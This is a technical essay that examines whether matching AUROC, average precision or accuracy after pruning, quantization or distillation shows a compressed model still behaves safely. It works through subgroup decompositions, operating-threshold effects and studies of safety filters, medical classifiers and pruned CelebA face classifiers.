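# Whether equal ranking scores show that a compressed model is still safe

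## Compression, ranking metrics and what a certificate would have to say

Model compression makes a trained machine learning model smaller, faster or cheaper to run while keeping its behaviour close to that of the original, or full, model. Before releasing a compressed model, developers usually run both versions on held-out data (examples kept out of training) and compare an overall score. If the scores are nearly equal, the two models are at parity, and developers often treat them as interchangeable. For a model that reads medical scans or blocks dangerous requests, parity then serves as an informal safety certificate. Whether that certificate is justified depends on what compression changes inside the model and what the score measures.

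### Why developers compress models, and how

Models are compressed mainly because of their size. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* gives the example of a language model with 70 billion weights (the numbers a network learns in training), which takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight and about 35 GB at 4 bits. Most hospitals also cannot send protected patient data to a cloud service, as Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) point out in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, so the model has to fit on a local machine. Size is also a problem for safety filters, the classifiers that flag harmful requests to a language model or harmful replies from it. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) report that current open filters have 1 to 9 billion weights and take seconds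 per request on an ordinary processor, while one of their small replacements takes about 24 milliseconds.

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero. *Compress and Compare* (Boggust, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest version, which removes the weights with the smallest absolute values first. Removing weights that have little effect on typical inputs can still change the output a lot on unusual ones. For example, suppose one unit has the weights 0.84, −0.03, 0.40, 0.05, −0.67 and 0.02, and it multiplies each weight by an input and adds up the products. Pruning to 50% sparsity (the share of weights removed) zeroes −0.03, 0.05 and 0.02. If all six inputs equal 1, the output drops only from 0.61 to 0.57. If the fourth input is 10 and the rest are still 1, it drops from 1.06 to 0.57.

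Quantization keeps all the weights but stores each with fewer bits, 8, 4 or even 2 instead of 16 or 32, according to *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026). Sometimes it also covers the activations, the intermediate values the network computes as it runs. Four bits can hold the whole numbers from −7 to 7. With a step of 0.12, the same six weights become 7, 0, 3, 0, −6 and 0 steps, or 0.84, 0, 0.36, 0, −0.72 and 0. If every input is 1, the output is now 0.48 instead of 0.61. Practical methods choose the steps and the rounding more cleverly, but some rounding error always remains.

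Distillation trains a new, smaller model (the student) to imitate the outputs of the full model (the teacher). Suppose the teacher gives a request a 0.90 probability of being harmful and the student gives it 0.60. A common training penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Here it is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4}\approx 0.23,$$

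and it falls to zero when the student also answers 0.90. Training nudges the student's weights to shrink this penalty over many examples. If the teacher is wrong about a request, the student learns the wrong answer too. Nothing ties the student to the teacher on kinds of input that the training examples leave out.

The three methods differ in how much space they save, how long they take to apply and whether they make the model faster. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) measured them on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model that takes up 14.96 GB uncompressed. Quantization to 4 bits cut it to 5.40 GB in under twenty minutes. Distilled versions of about half the size took up roughly 8.5 GB and needed an estimated 120 to 140 hours of training. Zeroing half the weights saved no space, because a stored zero takes as much room as any other number, and it made the model noticeably faster only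 when the zeros fell in a regular pattern that the hardware could exploit. Developers also combine the methods, for instance by pruning a model and then using the original as a teacher to repair it.

### Three scores computed by hand

Many of the models at issue produce a score for each item, and a ranking metric grades the order into which those scores put the items. Imagine a safety filter whose full and compressed versions score six requests like this:

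| Rank | Request | Full model | Compressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 | harmless | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 3 | harmful | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 4 | harmless | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 5 | harmful | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 6 | harmless | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Both versions put the requests in the same order, so any metric that depends only on order gives them the same grade.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive item (here, a harmful request) scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. For example, three harmful and three harmless requests make nine pairs. If the harmful requests rank first, third and fifth by score, they score above three, two and one of the harmless requests respectively. That is 6 of 9 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Random scoring would average 0.5.

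Precision is the share of flagged items that are positive. Average precision, also known as AUPRC, is the mean of the precision values at each harmful request, each calculated over the items from the top of the list down to that request. Here the values are 1 of 1 (1), 2 of 3 (0.67) and 3 of 5 (0.60), and their mean is 0.76.

Unlike AUROC, average precision depends on how common positives are. If each harmless request in the table were replaced with ten that score about the same, AUROC would stay at 0.67, but the three precisions would become 1, 2/12 and 3/23, and average precision would fall to 0.43. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to validating image analysis, gives a more extreme example of a classifier with an AUROC of 0.95 but an average precision of 0.32 on a rare class.

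For that reason Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for radiologists, prefer average precision where disease is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject this as a general rule. They prove that correcting any one misordered pair of neighbours raises AUROC by the same amount, whereas average precision rises more when the pair is near the top. In the table, for example, swapping ranks 2 and 3 raises AUROC to 0.78 and average precision to 0.87, while swapping ranks 4 and 5 also raises AUROC to 0.78 but raises average precision only to 0.81. They also show that, when positives are much rarer in one group than in another, the correction that raises average precision most tends to be in the group with more positives. A steady average precision is therefore rather weak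 evidence about groups in which positives are rare, and these groups are often the reason for concern.

Search engines have their own metric, nDCG@10 (normalized discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results). Each relevant document earns credit that shrinks with its rank $i$, and the total is divided by what a perfect ordering would earn:

$$\mathrm{nDCG@10}=\frac{\mathrm{DCG@10}}{\mathrm{IDCG@10}},\qquad \mathrm{DCG@10}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{2^{rel_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)}.$$

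Here $rel_i$ is the relevance of the document at rank $i$, and IDCG@10 is the same sum for the perfect ordering. *From HNSW to Information-Theoretic Binarization* (2026) uses this version and justifies the cutoff by saying that users tend to look at only the top ten results. Other work, such as *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (2026), puts plain relevance in the numerator, which makes no difference when relevance is 0 or 1. If we treat the three harmful requests in the table as relevant documents at ranks 1, 3 and 5, their sum is 1 + 0.50 + 0.39 = 1.89. A perfect ordering would put them at ranks 1, 2 and 3, for a sum of 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 2.13, so NDCG@10 is 1.89 / 2.13 = 0.89.

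### The operating threshold

A deployed filter acts on scores above its operating threshold, for example by blocking a request or raising an alarm. The filters from da Cruz Filho and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5 by default for each category of harm. At 0.5, the full model in the table blocks two of the three harmful requests and two of the three harmless ones. The compressed model, whose scores are all 0.25 lower, blocks one harmful request and one harmless one. This halves its false alarm rate (the share of harmless items on which it acts), but it lets through two harmful requests instead of one. AUROC, average precision and nDCG@10 are the same for both models.

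The threshold is missing from these metrics by construction. McDermott and colleagues write AUROC as

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=1-\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\mathrm{FPR}(t)\right],$$

where FPR(t) is the false alarm rate at threshold $t$, and $t$ runs over the scores of the positive items. In the table those rates are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, and one minus their mean gives 0.67 again. The thresholds move with the model's own scores, so the number 0.5 on the deployed system never enters the calculation. This is a virtue when the aim is to compare models before anybody has settled on a use, but the compressed model replaces one that is already in use.

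Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, ran the same thought experiment on 1,200 constructed data points. Shifting every score left AUROC unchanged to machine precision, while accuracy at the old threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift. When Varshney instead weakened the signal relative to noise, AUROC changed by up to 0.13, and a new threshold recovered only 17 to 37% of the lost accuracy. Constructed data can show that the failure is possible, but not how often real compression causes it.

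Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap*, asked small language models to approve or escalate commands that an AI agent wanted to run on a computer. A model that answers in words has a threshold too, because it approves whenever "approve" is more probable than "escalate". Quantizing a 4-billion-weight model to 4 bits lowered its AUROC by 0.065 and raised its rate of false approvals, meaning approvals of commands it should have escalated, from 0.41 to 0.89. Even the full model exceeded the test's limit of 0.167. Most people wouldn't call a 0.065 drop parity, so this isn't a clean example of a steady score hiding a failure, but the drop alone doesn't show how much false approvals rose.

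Even among full-size filters, the one that ranks items best may not make the best decisions. Of the filters compared in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard has the highest average precision, 94.06 out of 100, but LLaDA-Guard has a higher F1, 84.91 to Qwen3Guard's 82.75. F1 balances precision against the share of harmful items caught at the threshold in use.

### Which behaviour has to survive

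Four kinds of behaviour count as safety-relevant here, and each calls for its own measurement.

In medicine, the behaviour that matters for safety is detecting a dangerous disease. Yan, Liang and Xia (2026) compress models that grade diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. In *OrdPrune-KD*, they argue that missing one case of the most severe grade is much worse than a false alarm, so the relevant number is the share of severe cases caught. In one of their datasets, grade 3 makes up only 7.3% of the images. For a safety filter, the behaviour is stopping harmful requests without blocking too many harmless ones. For a chat model, it is refusing harmful requests itself. Twagirayezu and Mitra count how many of 450 harmful medical requests a model declines. For any system that deals with people, it is treating groups alike, for example by making errors at similar rates for women and men.

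All four can differ between subgroups, which are parts of the data defined by a feature such as a disease, a demographic trait or a type of harm. Klontzas and colleagues therefore tell radiologists to check a tool's performance in clinically meaningful or vulnerable subgroups before relying on it.

A compressed model can also match the full model and still be unsafe, because the full model may itself be unsafe. The full models in Twagirayezu and Mitra's test refused between 10.2% and 74.9% of the harmful requests, and a compressed model that preserved the 10.2% refusal rate would not be safe in any ordinary sense.

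### Three claims of rising strength

"The compressed model is as good as the original" can mean at least three things.

- **No detected difference.** A comparison on some test set did not find a change in the overall score.
- **Bounded difference.** The change in the overall score lies within a margin stated in advance, say two points in either direction.
- **Preserved behaviour.** For each named subgroup, at the threshold the deployed system will use, the rates of missed harms and false alarms have stayed within stated limits.

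A small test can easily find no difference between two models because it can reliably detect only large ones. Suppose the score falls by one point and the uncertainty runs from a loss of five points to a gain of three. The test has detected no difference, but a loss of four points is still possible. With far more data, the range might shrink to a loss of between 0.2 and 1.8 points, which is a detected difference but lies within a two-point margin. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, insists that failing to find a difference is not evidence of equivalence, which needs a declared margin and a test of its own.

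Showing that compression preserved a model's behaviour is harder than bounding the difference in scores, and more data of the same kind does not help. An overall score averages over subgroups, so the compressed model can fail on a small subgroup without changing the score much. A ranking metric also does not depend on the decision threshold. Evaluators therefore have to name the subgroups, collect enough examples of each, and run both the original and compressed models at the settings they will have in use.

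In practice, people usually check parity instead of doing all of that work. The typical way to validate 8-bit quantization is to check that accuracy has held, according to *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026). People then tend to draw conclusions about behaviour. Twagirayezu and Mitra call 8-bit quantization "universally safe", citing a largest relative loss of 1.9%, but that figure covers only their three multiple-choice tests. In their open-ended test, one model's score on emergency cases fell from 0.289 to 0.262, a relative loss of 9.4%. That subgroup had 19 conversations, and the uncertainty around the full model's score alone ran from 0.09 to 0.49. The drop may well be noise, but 19 conversations are also too few to show that the compressed model is safe. *Quantized Machine Learning Models for Medical Imaging in Low-Resource Healthcare Settings* (2026)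 has better grounds for its conclusion, since it checks a compressed brain tumour classifier separately for each tumour category. But it takes the result as confirming clinical viability, which also depends on the patients and the threshold.

Parity could still be a decent, easily measured proxy for preserved behaviour if compressed models that rank items almost exactly as before usually also treat each subgroup almost exactly as before. Whether they do is an empirical question, and one early indication is discouraging. Across 17 combinations of language model and compression method, von Rad and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.04 between how much of its general performance and how much of its safety score a model retained. That is a small sample, and general performance is not a ranking metric. Better evidence has to come from cases where someone held the overall score steady and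 then examined the behaviour itself, in image and medical classifiers, safety filters, search models and chat models.

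## How an overall score can hold while a rare subgroup fails

AUROC is the share of positive-negative pairs that a model orders correctly. A subgroup with few positives contributes few of these pairs, so even a total failure on it lowers the overall score only slightly. Sorting the pairs by group gives the exact drop.

### Splitting AUROC by group

Suppose a test set has $P$ positives and $N$ negatives, and therefore $PN$ pairs. If group $g$ supplies $P_g$ of the positives and group $h$ supplies $N_h$ of the negatives, these two form $P_gN_h$ pairs, a fraction $p_g n_h$ of the total, where $p_g=P_g/P$ and $n_h=N_h/N$. Let $A_{gh}$ be the share of these pairs that the model orders correctly, in other words the AUROC of $g$'s positives against $h$'s negatives. Every pair belongs to exactly one combination of groups, so

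$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\sum_g\sum_h p_g\,n_h\,A_{gh}.$$

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, state this formula for scores that predict crime, illness or default. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, work through an example with two groups of three items. In the first group, the positives score 0.9 and 0.8 and the negative scores 0.4. In the second, the positive scores 0.6 and the negatives score 0.7 and 0.3.

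| Positives from | Negatives from | Share of all pairs | Correctly ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| first group | first group | 2/9 | 1.0 |
| first group | second group | 4/9 | 1.0 |
| second group | first group | 1/9 | 1.0 |
| second group | second group | 2/9 | 0.5 |

The overall AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89, although within the second group the model does no better than a coin toss.

To follow one group's positives, we can merge all the negatives. Writing $A_g$ for the AUROC of $g$'s positives against every negative, the formula shrinks to $\sum_g p_g A_g$. Now take a safety filter with an AUROC of 0.95 on 1,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests, and suppose that ten of the harmful requests, 1%, concern one rare kind of harm. Compression leaves the filter unable to tell these ten from harmless requests, so their AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.50. The overall score falls by

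$$0.01\times(0.95-0.50)=0.0045,$$

from 0.95 to 0.9455. If the AUROC of the other 990 harmful requests happened to rise by slightly more than 0.0045, the overall score would not fall at all.

The change is large for the people the filter protects. Suppose the filter blocks 5% of harmless requests, and the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width when converted to log-odds (a scale with no upper or lower limit, on which a score of 0.5 becomes 0). With an AUROC of 0.95, the filter catches about 75% of harmful requests. If the ten rare ones now score like harmless requests, it catches only 5% of them, so it typically stops at most one instead of seven or eight. The overall catch rate drops only from 75.2% to 74.5%. Replacing AUROC with a measure taken at the operating threshold therefore doesn't solve the problem, because an average over all harmful requests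 still gives the subgroup a weight of 1%.

### Whether a test would notice the drop

The standard error of an AUROC is the typical distance between the value on a test set and the value on unlimited data. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula for it. With $A$ for the AUROC,

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(P-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(N-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{PN}}.$$

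Here $Q_1$ is the chance that two random positives both outscore a random negative, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one random positive outscores two random negatives. Hanley and McNeil approximate them by $Q_1=A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2=2A^2/(1+A)$. These expressions are based on a particular distribution of scores, but Hanley and McNeil got similar answers with other plausible distributions.

For the filter, $Q_1$ is 0.905 and $Q_2$ is 0.926. The three terms in the numerator are 0.05, 2.26 and 231.39, which gives a standard error of 0.0048, larger than the drop of 0.0045. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the third term, which in effect depends on the number of harmful requests. Having ten times as many of them would cut the standard error to 0.0016, but it would stay at 0.0048 if only the harmless requests increased tenfold.

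This is the uncertainty of a single model's score. With separate test sets of this size, the standard error of the difference between the two models would be about 0.0068. Normally both models score the same requests, and a request that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so much of the sampling error cancels out. If the two AUROC estimates have correlation $r$, the standard error of their difference is roughly $\mathrm{SE}\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. At $r=0.9$ that is 0.0022, and the drop is about two standard errors, just enough to detect. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), Hanley and McNeil's follow-up, gives the correction for AUROCs from the same patients.

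Pairing can greatly reduce the number of patients a study needs. In *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculated how many patients a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in AUROC from 0.80 to 0.82. With continuous scores, it needs 2,807 patients with the disease and 2,807 without if the two tests' results correlate weakly (0.3), but 909 of each if they correlate strongly (0.8). A full model and its compressed version often agree more closely than two different medical tests do, so comparing them may require fewer patients.

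But a more sensitive test only measures the overall drop more precisely. Even with unlimited data, a developer would learn only that AUROC had fallen by 0.0045, well inside a two-point equivalence margin, and not that the whole loss came from one kind of request.

### Same order, different decisions

A uniform shift in scores, like the one in the earlier table of six requests, does not change AUROC, no matter how many items it affects. Neither does any other strictly increasing change, such as squaring the scores or subtracting a constant from their log-odds. A proof in *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) relies on average precision having the same property. Rounding can change AUROC because it can turn two distinct scores into a tie.

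We can take the filter as it was before it failed on the rare harm, with a threshold of 0.5 (zero log-odds). Compression might lower the log-odds of all requests by 1, or raise them all by 1. If it lowers them, a request that used to score 0.73 now scores 0.5.

| | Full model | Log-odds down by 1 | Log-odds up by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Harmful requests caught, of 1,000 | 752 | 375 | 954 |
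| Harmless requests blocked, of 10,000 | 500 | 41 | 2,595 |

The downward shift halves the number of harmful requests the filter catches, but lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.27 restores all the old decisions. Anyone who checks the catch rate and the false alarm rate at the old threshold will see the problem.

A shift confined to one subgroup is harder to correct. Suppose the log-odds fall by 1 for only the ten rare harmful requests. Their catch rate halves in the same way, their AUROC against all harmless requests falls from 0.95 to about 0.83, and overall AUROC falls by 0.0012. Lowering the threshold to 0.27 for all requests would catch these ten at the old rate, but it would also block 2,595 harmless requests instead of 500.

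### AUROCs for a subgroup

An evaluator who suspects that the model fails on a particular subgroup can calculate that subgroup's terms of the decomposition separately. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) proposes three such scores for classifiers that detect toxic comments, meaning comments rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a conversation. The paper calls all comments outside the subgroup the background.

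| Score | Toxic comments from | Non-toxic comments from | What a low value reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUROC | subgroup | subgroup | The model cannot separate toxic from non-toxic within the subgroup |
| Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) | background | subgroup | Harmless comments in the subgroup score too high, so false alarms are likely |
| Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) | subgroup | background | Toxic comments in the subgroup score too low, so misses are likely |

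They tested these scores on two versions of the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, a public comment-scoring service. The test set had 77,000 simple sentences, half of them toxic, built from templates around 50 identity terms. For sentences containing "homosexual", the first version had a subgroup AUROC of 0.98 and a BNSP score of 1.0, but a BPSN score of 0.43, meaning that a harmless sentence with that word usually scored higher than a toxic sentence without it. A later version, trained to reduce this bias, had a BPSN score of 0.91.

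The first version would have passed a check within the subgroup alone. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) explains why. A model can give every harmless mention of a group a high toxicity score and still have a high subgroup AUROC, as long as it scores toxic mentions even higher. The overall AUROC would barely change either. If a subgroup supplies 1% of the harmless comments and hardly any toxic ones, a fall in its BPSN score from 0.95 to 0.43 lowers the overall AUROC by about 0.005.

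Kallus and Zhou found the same kind of gap in COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending. They trained a model to rank people who did not reoffend within two years above people who committed another violent offence. When people were compared only with others of the same race, the model's AUROC was 0.737 for Black people and 0.701 for white people, so it looked slightly better for Black people. But it did worse for Black people when the comparison was between races. It ranked white people who did not reoffend above Black people who did in 81.3% of pairs, but ranked Black people who did not reoffend above white people who did in only 60.4%.

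All three subgroup AUROCs can stay high despite a shift in scores that matters at a fixed threshold. In one of Borkan and colleagues' simulations, the subgroup's scores moved upwards, but not far enough to mix its harmless comments with the background's toxic ones, and all three AUROCs stayed at 0.99 or above. To detect such shifts, they also compare subgroup and background comments of the same kind, toxic with toxic and harmless with harmless. Their average equality gap is one half minus the chance that a random background comment scores higher than a random subgroup comment of the same kind. The gap is zero when neither group tends to score higher, and it was 0.42 in this simulation.

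The average equality gap averages over thresholds, so it can miss differences that cancel out. In *Learning Fair Scoring Functions*, Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020) construct two groups of creditworthy borrowers. In one, the scores are spread fairly evenly between 0.6 and 1. In the other, most are above 0.8 but some are very low. Both groups have the same AUROC against people who default, yet at a strict threshold the bank approves very different shares of the two groups. They conclude that fairness requirements have to apply at the thresholds the bank might use. The same reasoning holds for compression. A subgroup AUROC is good for diagnosing where a model's ranking has gone wrong, but users experience the catch rate and false alarm rate at the operating threshold.

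Combining the subgroup scores into one number brings back the averaging problem unless the formula penalises low values. According to Garg and colleagues, Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, weighted overall AUROC and three bias scores at one quarter each. Each bias score was a power mean over subgroups, with a negative power that pulls the result towards the worst subgroup's score. If nine subgroups score 0.95 and one scores 0.50, the ordinary mean is 0.905, but the power mean with a power of −5 is 0.74.

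Calculating a subgroup's score requires defining the subgroup first. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun et al., 2025) searches combinations of recorded attributes, such as women in rural housing, for subgroups where a model's AUROC or average precision is unusually poor. It then tests each candidate on fresh data against 1,000 random subsets of the same size and class balance, and corrects for the number of candidates. The search can use only recorded attributes, and its optional preference for larger subgroups, which reduces chance findings, makes it less likely to find rare subgroups.

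### How average precision weights groups

Average precision is a mean over the positives, so it also splits by group. It is the sum, over all groups, of each group's share of the positives times the mean precision at that group's positives. In the filter example, where ten rare harmful requests begin to score like harmless ones, average precision would fall by roughly 0.006 from about 0.75. That drop is slightly larger than AUROC's but no more likely to cause concern.

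Average precision gives more weight to the top of the ranking, and a formula from McDermott and colleagues shows why:

$$\mathrm{AUPRC}=1-P(\text{negative})\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score}>t)}\right].$$

As in the AUROC formula, $t$ runs over the scores of the positive items. The new denominator is the share of all items that score above $t$. This share is tiny near the top of the ranking, so a false alarm there lowers the metric far more than one near the bottom.

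When compression lowers a subgroup's ranking, average precision is more sensitive than AUROC if the full model ranked the subgroup highly, and less sensitive if it already ranked the subgroup poorly. In the filter example, suppose the ten rare requests first outscore 99.9% of harmless requests, and only 95% after compression. Overall AUROC falls by only 0.0005, but precision at their position falls from 0.96 to 0.60, which lowers average precision by about 0.0036. If they instead drop from outscoring 80% of harmless requests to 50%, AUROC falls by 0.0030. Precision at their position was already only 0.32 and falls to 0.17, so average precision falls by about 0.0015.

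McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend AUROC for early cancer screening, where a missed case is very harmful and the threshold is likely to be low. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), on finding a rare heart disorder, instead uses average precision as its main metric, on the grounds that a screening tool operates at the top of the ranked list. The two papers differ less over the metrics than over where the threshold will be, which a developer replacing a deployed model already knows.

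The emphasis on the top of the list also affects groups with few positives. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups in which 5% and 1% of items were positive. They repeatedly tried small random reshufflings of the scores and kept whichever raised the chosen metric most. Selecting by overall AUROC raised both groups' AUROCs together, while selecting by average precision favored the group with more positives and lowered the other group's AUROC. On four real datasets, the bias grew with the difference in the groups' rates of positives (rank correlation 0.905), though results were mixed where the rates were similar. The experiments did not involve compression, but a developer who tries many pruning settings and keeps the one with the best average precision is making the same kind of choice.

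Average precision is also hard to compare across subgroups because it depends on how common positives are in each. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for subgroup analysis, offers an adjusted version for this reason, but that version is often undefined for small samples with few positives. Comparing the full and compressed models on the same subgroup needs no such adjustment, because the share of positives is the same for both.

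### When parity does limit the damage

Parity is informative about large subgroups. Suppose a subgroup holds a share $p$ of the positives, overall AUROC has fallen by $\delta$, and the AUROC of the remaining positives has risen by at most $\varepsilon$. Then the subgroup's AUROC against all negatives can have fallen by at most

$$\frac{\delta+(1-p)\,\varepsilon}{p}.$$

For an overall drop of 0.0045, the limits are as follows.

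| Subgroup's share of positives | Largest drop if the rest did not improve | Largest drop if the rest improved by up to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.45 | no useful limit |
| 10% | 0.045 | 0.135 |
| 30% | 0.015 | 0.038 |
| 50% | 0.009 | 0.019 |

Near-equal AUROC is meaningful evidence that compression preserved the ranking for a subgroup with half the positives, but almost no evidence for one with 1%. These limits assume the overall drop is known exactly, so sampling error widens them. They also don't cover score shifts that leave the order unchanged.

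A nearly perfect overall score also limits how badly a subgroup can fail, because few pairs are misordered. If the compressed model has an AUROC of 0.999, at most 0.1% of all pairs are wrong. Even if every one of them involved the same 1% of positives, that subgroup's AUROC would still be at least 0.90. At an overall AUROC of 0.95, a 1% subgroup's AUROC could be as low as 0.

Comparing the two models' scores item by item gives the best assurance. If no score has changed by more than 0.02, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 can have changed its decision only on requests that the full model scored between 0.48 and 0.52, whichever subgroup they belong to. This check needs no labels, so a developer can run it on large amounts of ordinary traffic. But it has to use the largest change, or the changes within each subgroup, because the average change, like AUROC, can hide large changes on a few requests.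 If the scores of ten of the 11,000 requests changed by 0.9 and the rest stayed the same, the average change would be less than 0.001.

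## Pruned face classifiers: steady accuracy and uneven new errors

Image classifiers provided the first evidence that real compression can make a model worse for a subgroup while its overall score holds. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) looked for classes and images that are affected more than average when a network shrinks. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) examined how the new errors were distributed across men and women, and young and old people. Accuracy, the share of images classified correctly, held roughly steady in both studies. Neither tests a ranking metric, but accuracy is also an average and can hide harm to small groups in the same way.

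### One classifier for blond hair

CelebA contains about 200,000 celebrity photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "male", "young" and "blond hair". Hooker and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, to predict the blond label. The task is artificial, but it makes errors easy to count by sex and age. Blond women make up 14% of the training images, and blond men only 0.85%.

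The researchers gradually removed the smallest weights during training, reaching sparsities between 30% and 99%. Separately, they tried two kinds of 8-bit quantization after training. They trained 30 models at each level of compression because each training run produces a slightly different network.

| Version | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model | 94.73% |
| 30% pruned | 94.75% |
| 50% pruned | 94.81% |
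| 70% pruned | 94.44% |
| 90% pruned | 94.07% |
| 95% pruned | 93.39% |
| 99% pruned | 90.98% |
| 8-bit, either kind | 94.65% |

Overall accuracy makes the harm from pruning look small. According to *ExMap* (2024), 17,302 of the 19,962 images in CelebA's official test set show people who are not blond, so a classifier that never answered "blond" would score 86.7%. The full model scores eight points higher, and pruning it to 95% sparsity loses 1.3 points, about a sixth of that lead. That loss would still pass a two-point equivalence margin.

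At 95% pruning, the false positive rate (here, the share of non-blond people labelled blond) rose by 12.7% overall in relative terms. It rose by 6.3% for women, 49.5% for men and 101.9% for older men, meaning men without the "young" label. The base rates were tiny, though. The rate for men went from 0.93% to 1.39%, and for older men from 1.12% to 2.25%. Multiplying the published rates, which are averages over 10 models, by the group sizes in *ExMap* gives the typical number of errors per model:

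| Kind of error | Images at risk | Full model | 95% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond men labelled blond | 7,535 | 70 | 105 |
| Non-blond women labelled blond | 9,767 | 402 | 429 |
| Blond men missed | 180 | 113 | 122 |
| Blond women missed | 2,480 | 473 | 664 |

The "49.5%" is therefore 35 photographs, nearly all of older men, whose false positives went from roughly 32 to 65. If the two totals for men were independent counts, their difference would have a standard error of about 13, so the rise is probably real. However, older men had the worst result of the several subgroups the study compared.

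Most of the additional errors (190 of about 260) come from blond women whom the pruned model fails to label blond. Total error rates rose by almost the same proportion for men (24.5%) and women (24.7%), but the rise in percentage points was three times as large for women. The full model already missed 62.7% of blond men, the rarest group. Pruning raised that to 67.9%, a smaller increase than for blond women, whose miss rate rose from 19.1% to 26.8%.

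Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression sacrifices rare features to preserve overall performance. I would claim only that the new errors are spread unevenly across groups. Which group is most affected depends on whether one measures the relative rise in its error rate, the rise in percentage points or the number of additional people misclassified. An evaluator who reports only the relative rise will tend to pick out whichever group had the lowest error rate before compression.

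### Finding the affected images without subgroup labels

Counting errors by group requires group labels, which most datasets lack. To work without them, Hooker and colleagues take a majority vote among the 30 full models and another among the 30 compressed ones, then list every image on which the two votes differ. The procedure doesn't need correct answers either, so it also works on unlabelled images.

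Listing only the photographs whose majority label changes can include small shifts in the vote and miss large ones. Suppose 16 of 30 full models label one photograph blond and 14 of 30 pruned models do. The photograph goes on the list because the majority flips, although the count has changed by only two. If all 30 full models label another photograph blond and only 17 pruned models do, the majority is unchanged and the photograph stays off the list. The 2020 paper therefore adds a score that sums the sizes of the changes in votes across the labels. It is 4 for the first photograph and 26 for the second. An auditor can rank all images by this score and inspect the top 1%, or as many as time allows.

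The list is useful for an audit because it is short and under-represented attributes appear on it more often than in the training data. A person reviewing it will find groups that nobody thought to name beforehand and that a search over recorded attributes cannot find. Researchers have since applied the method to medical images, and churn in language models is closely related.

Both the full and the pruned models do badly on the listed images. In CelebA, accuracy on the list for 90% pruning was 50.4%, against about 94% overall. Part of this drop is arithmetic. With only two possible labels, exactly one of the majorities is right whenever they differ, so their accuracies on the list must add up to 100%. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, is a better test because both majorities can be wrong. The full model's accuracy on ImageNet was 76.8% on all images, but 39.8% on those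 listed at 90% pruning and 26.2% on those listed at 30%, so the listed images were hard even for the uncompressed model.

The CelebA counts need some caution. The published list grows from 555 images at 30% pruning to 5,057 at 95%, but the larger count is either wrong or includes images from outside the test set. An image is listed only if at least half the full models or half the pruned models misclassified it. If all 5,057 were test images, an average full model and an average pruned model would make at least 2,528 errors combined, but they make only about 2,370 on the whole test set.

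The method also lacks a baseline, since two batches of full models would disagree on some images too. On ImageNet, rounding weights to 16 bits produced a list of 2,019 images out of 50,000, even though it barely changes a network's output. The lists for 8-bit quantization were only slightly longer, at 2,093 and 2,193, while 90% pruning gave 5,136. I suspect noise between batches accounts for about 2,000 of the images on each list.

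Hooker and colleagues also tested whether each class's accuracy had changed by more or less than overall accuracy, at a significance level that would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance. The test flagged 58 classes for 16-bit weights, 119 and 144 for the two 8-bit methods, and 637 for 90% pruning. So 8-bit quantization did affect classes somewhat unevenly, but much less than heavy pruning did.

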